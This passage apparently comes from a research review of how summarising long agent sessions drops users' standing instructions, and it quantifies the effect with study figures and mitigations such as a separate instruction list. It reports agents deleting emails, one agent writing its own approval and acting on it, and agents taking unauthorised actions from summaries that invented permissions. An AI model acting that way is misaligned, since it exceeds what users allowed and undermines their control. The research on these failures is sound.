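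Those sessions came from 20 summaries, each used five times, and only five of the summaries had kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the total from 30 sessions to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it.

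*Governance Decay* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing instruction is the cause. Its agents broke a rule in 38 per cent of the 315 cases where the summary omitted it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. For one model, GLM, restoring the omitted rule to the summary cut violations from 60 per cent to zero.

Wang and colleagues measured how often instructions remain after compaction by inserting 15 different ones into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. Examples include "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form" and a request for metric units. On average, only 17 per cent were still present afterwards.

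That average combines very different methods. One keeps only the last five turns and another keeps only selected words, without writing a summary, and both preserved almost nothing. Summaries by three small or medium-sized open models kept about 9 per cent on average, and those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50 per cent. With a prompt that includes a section for the user's constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 88 per cent in tool-using sessions and 98 per cent in research sessions, but only 7 per cent in chats.

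The chats were an especially hard test because Wang and colleagues made each one by joining more than a hundred separate conversations, with the instruction at the beginning. A summariser might reasonably treat that instruction as expired, although its wording specified "the rest of this session". However, the methods tested did not do much better with instructions that people had written in real bug reports, and none kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

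An instruction's position and wording affected whether it was kept. In tool-using sessions, one open model, gpt-oss-120b, kept 36 per cent of instructions from the start, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end. Calling the instruction important raised its survival rate from 24 to 38 per cent. In chats, repeating it helped up to about ten times, with little gain after that.

Most of the loss may happen at the first summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents had three rules from the user to follow. About one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If two rules survive the first summary and one survives the next nine, each rule has about a 93 per cent chance of surviving each later summary, which is similar to the 89 per cent of correct rules that GPT-6.1 Sol's notes retained from one life to the next. A model seems to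 copy a clear statement fairly reliably once it is in the summary. The agents in Yibo Liu's chains lost much more over repeated summaries because they still had to work out their rules, whereas the user's rules were complete from the start.

Summaries can also add permissions or restrictions that the record doesn't support. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found these in about 4 to 7 per cent of two models' summaries. In one set of tests, agents working from such summaries took an unauthorised action in 16 of 60 runs. Correcting the permission in the summaries reduced this to 4 runs, and giving the agents the full history reduced it to none.

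The full history did not always help as much. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that followed an instruction and one that broke it. The model chose correctly 49 per cent of the time when it had never received the instruction, 54 per cent after compaction, and 65 per cent with the complete history, where the instruction came at the start of 100,000 tokens. Repeating the instruction after the summary raised the figure to 96 per cent. Context dilution had therefore weakened the instruction even in the complete history.

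Wang and colleagues solve this by storing instructions outside the summary. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to a separate list, which the software attaches after every summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, and agents that received it chose correctly 93 to 96 per cent of the time. A summariser asked to preserve every instruction kept at most 38 per cent of them in chats. However, the small model only adds to the list, so an instruction could stay there after the user withdraws it.
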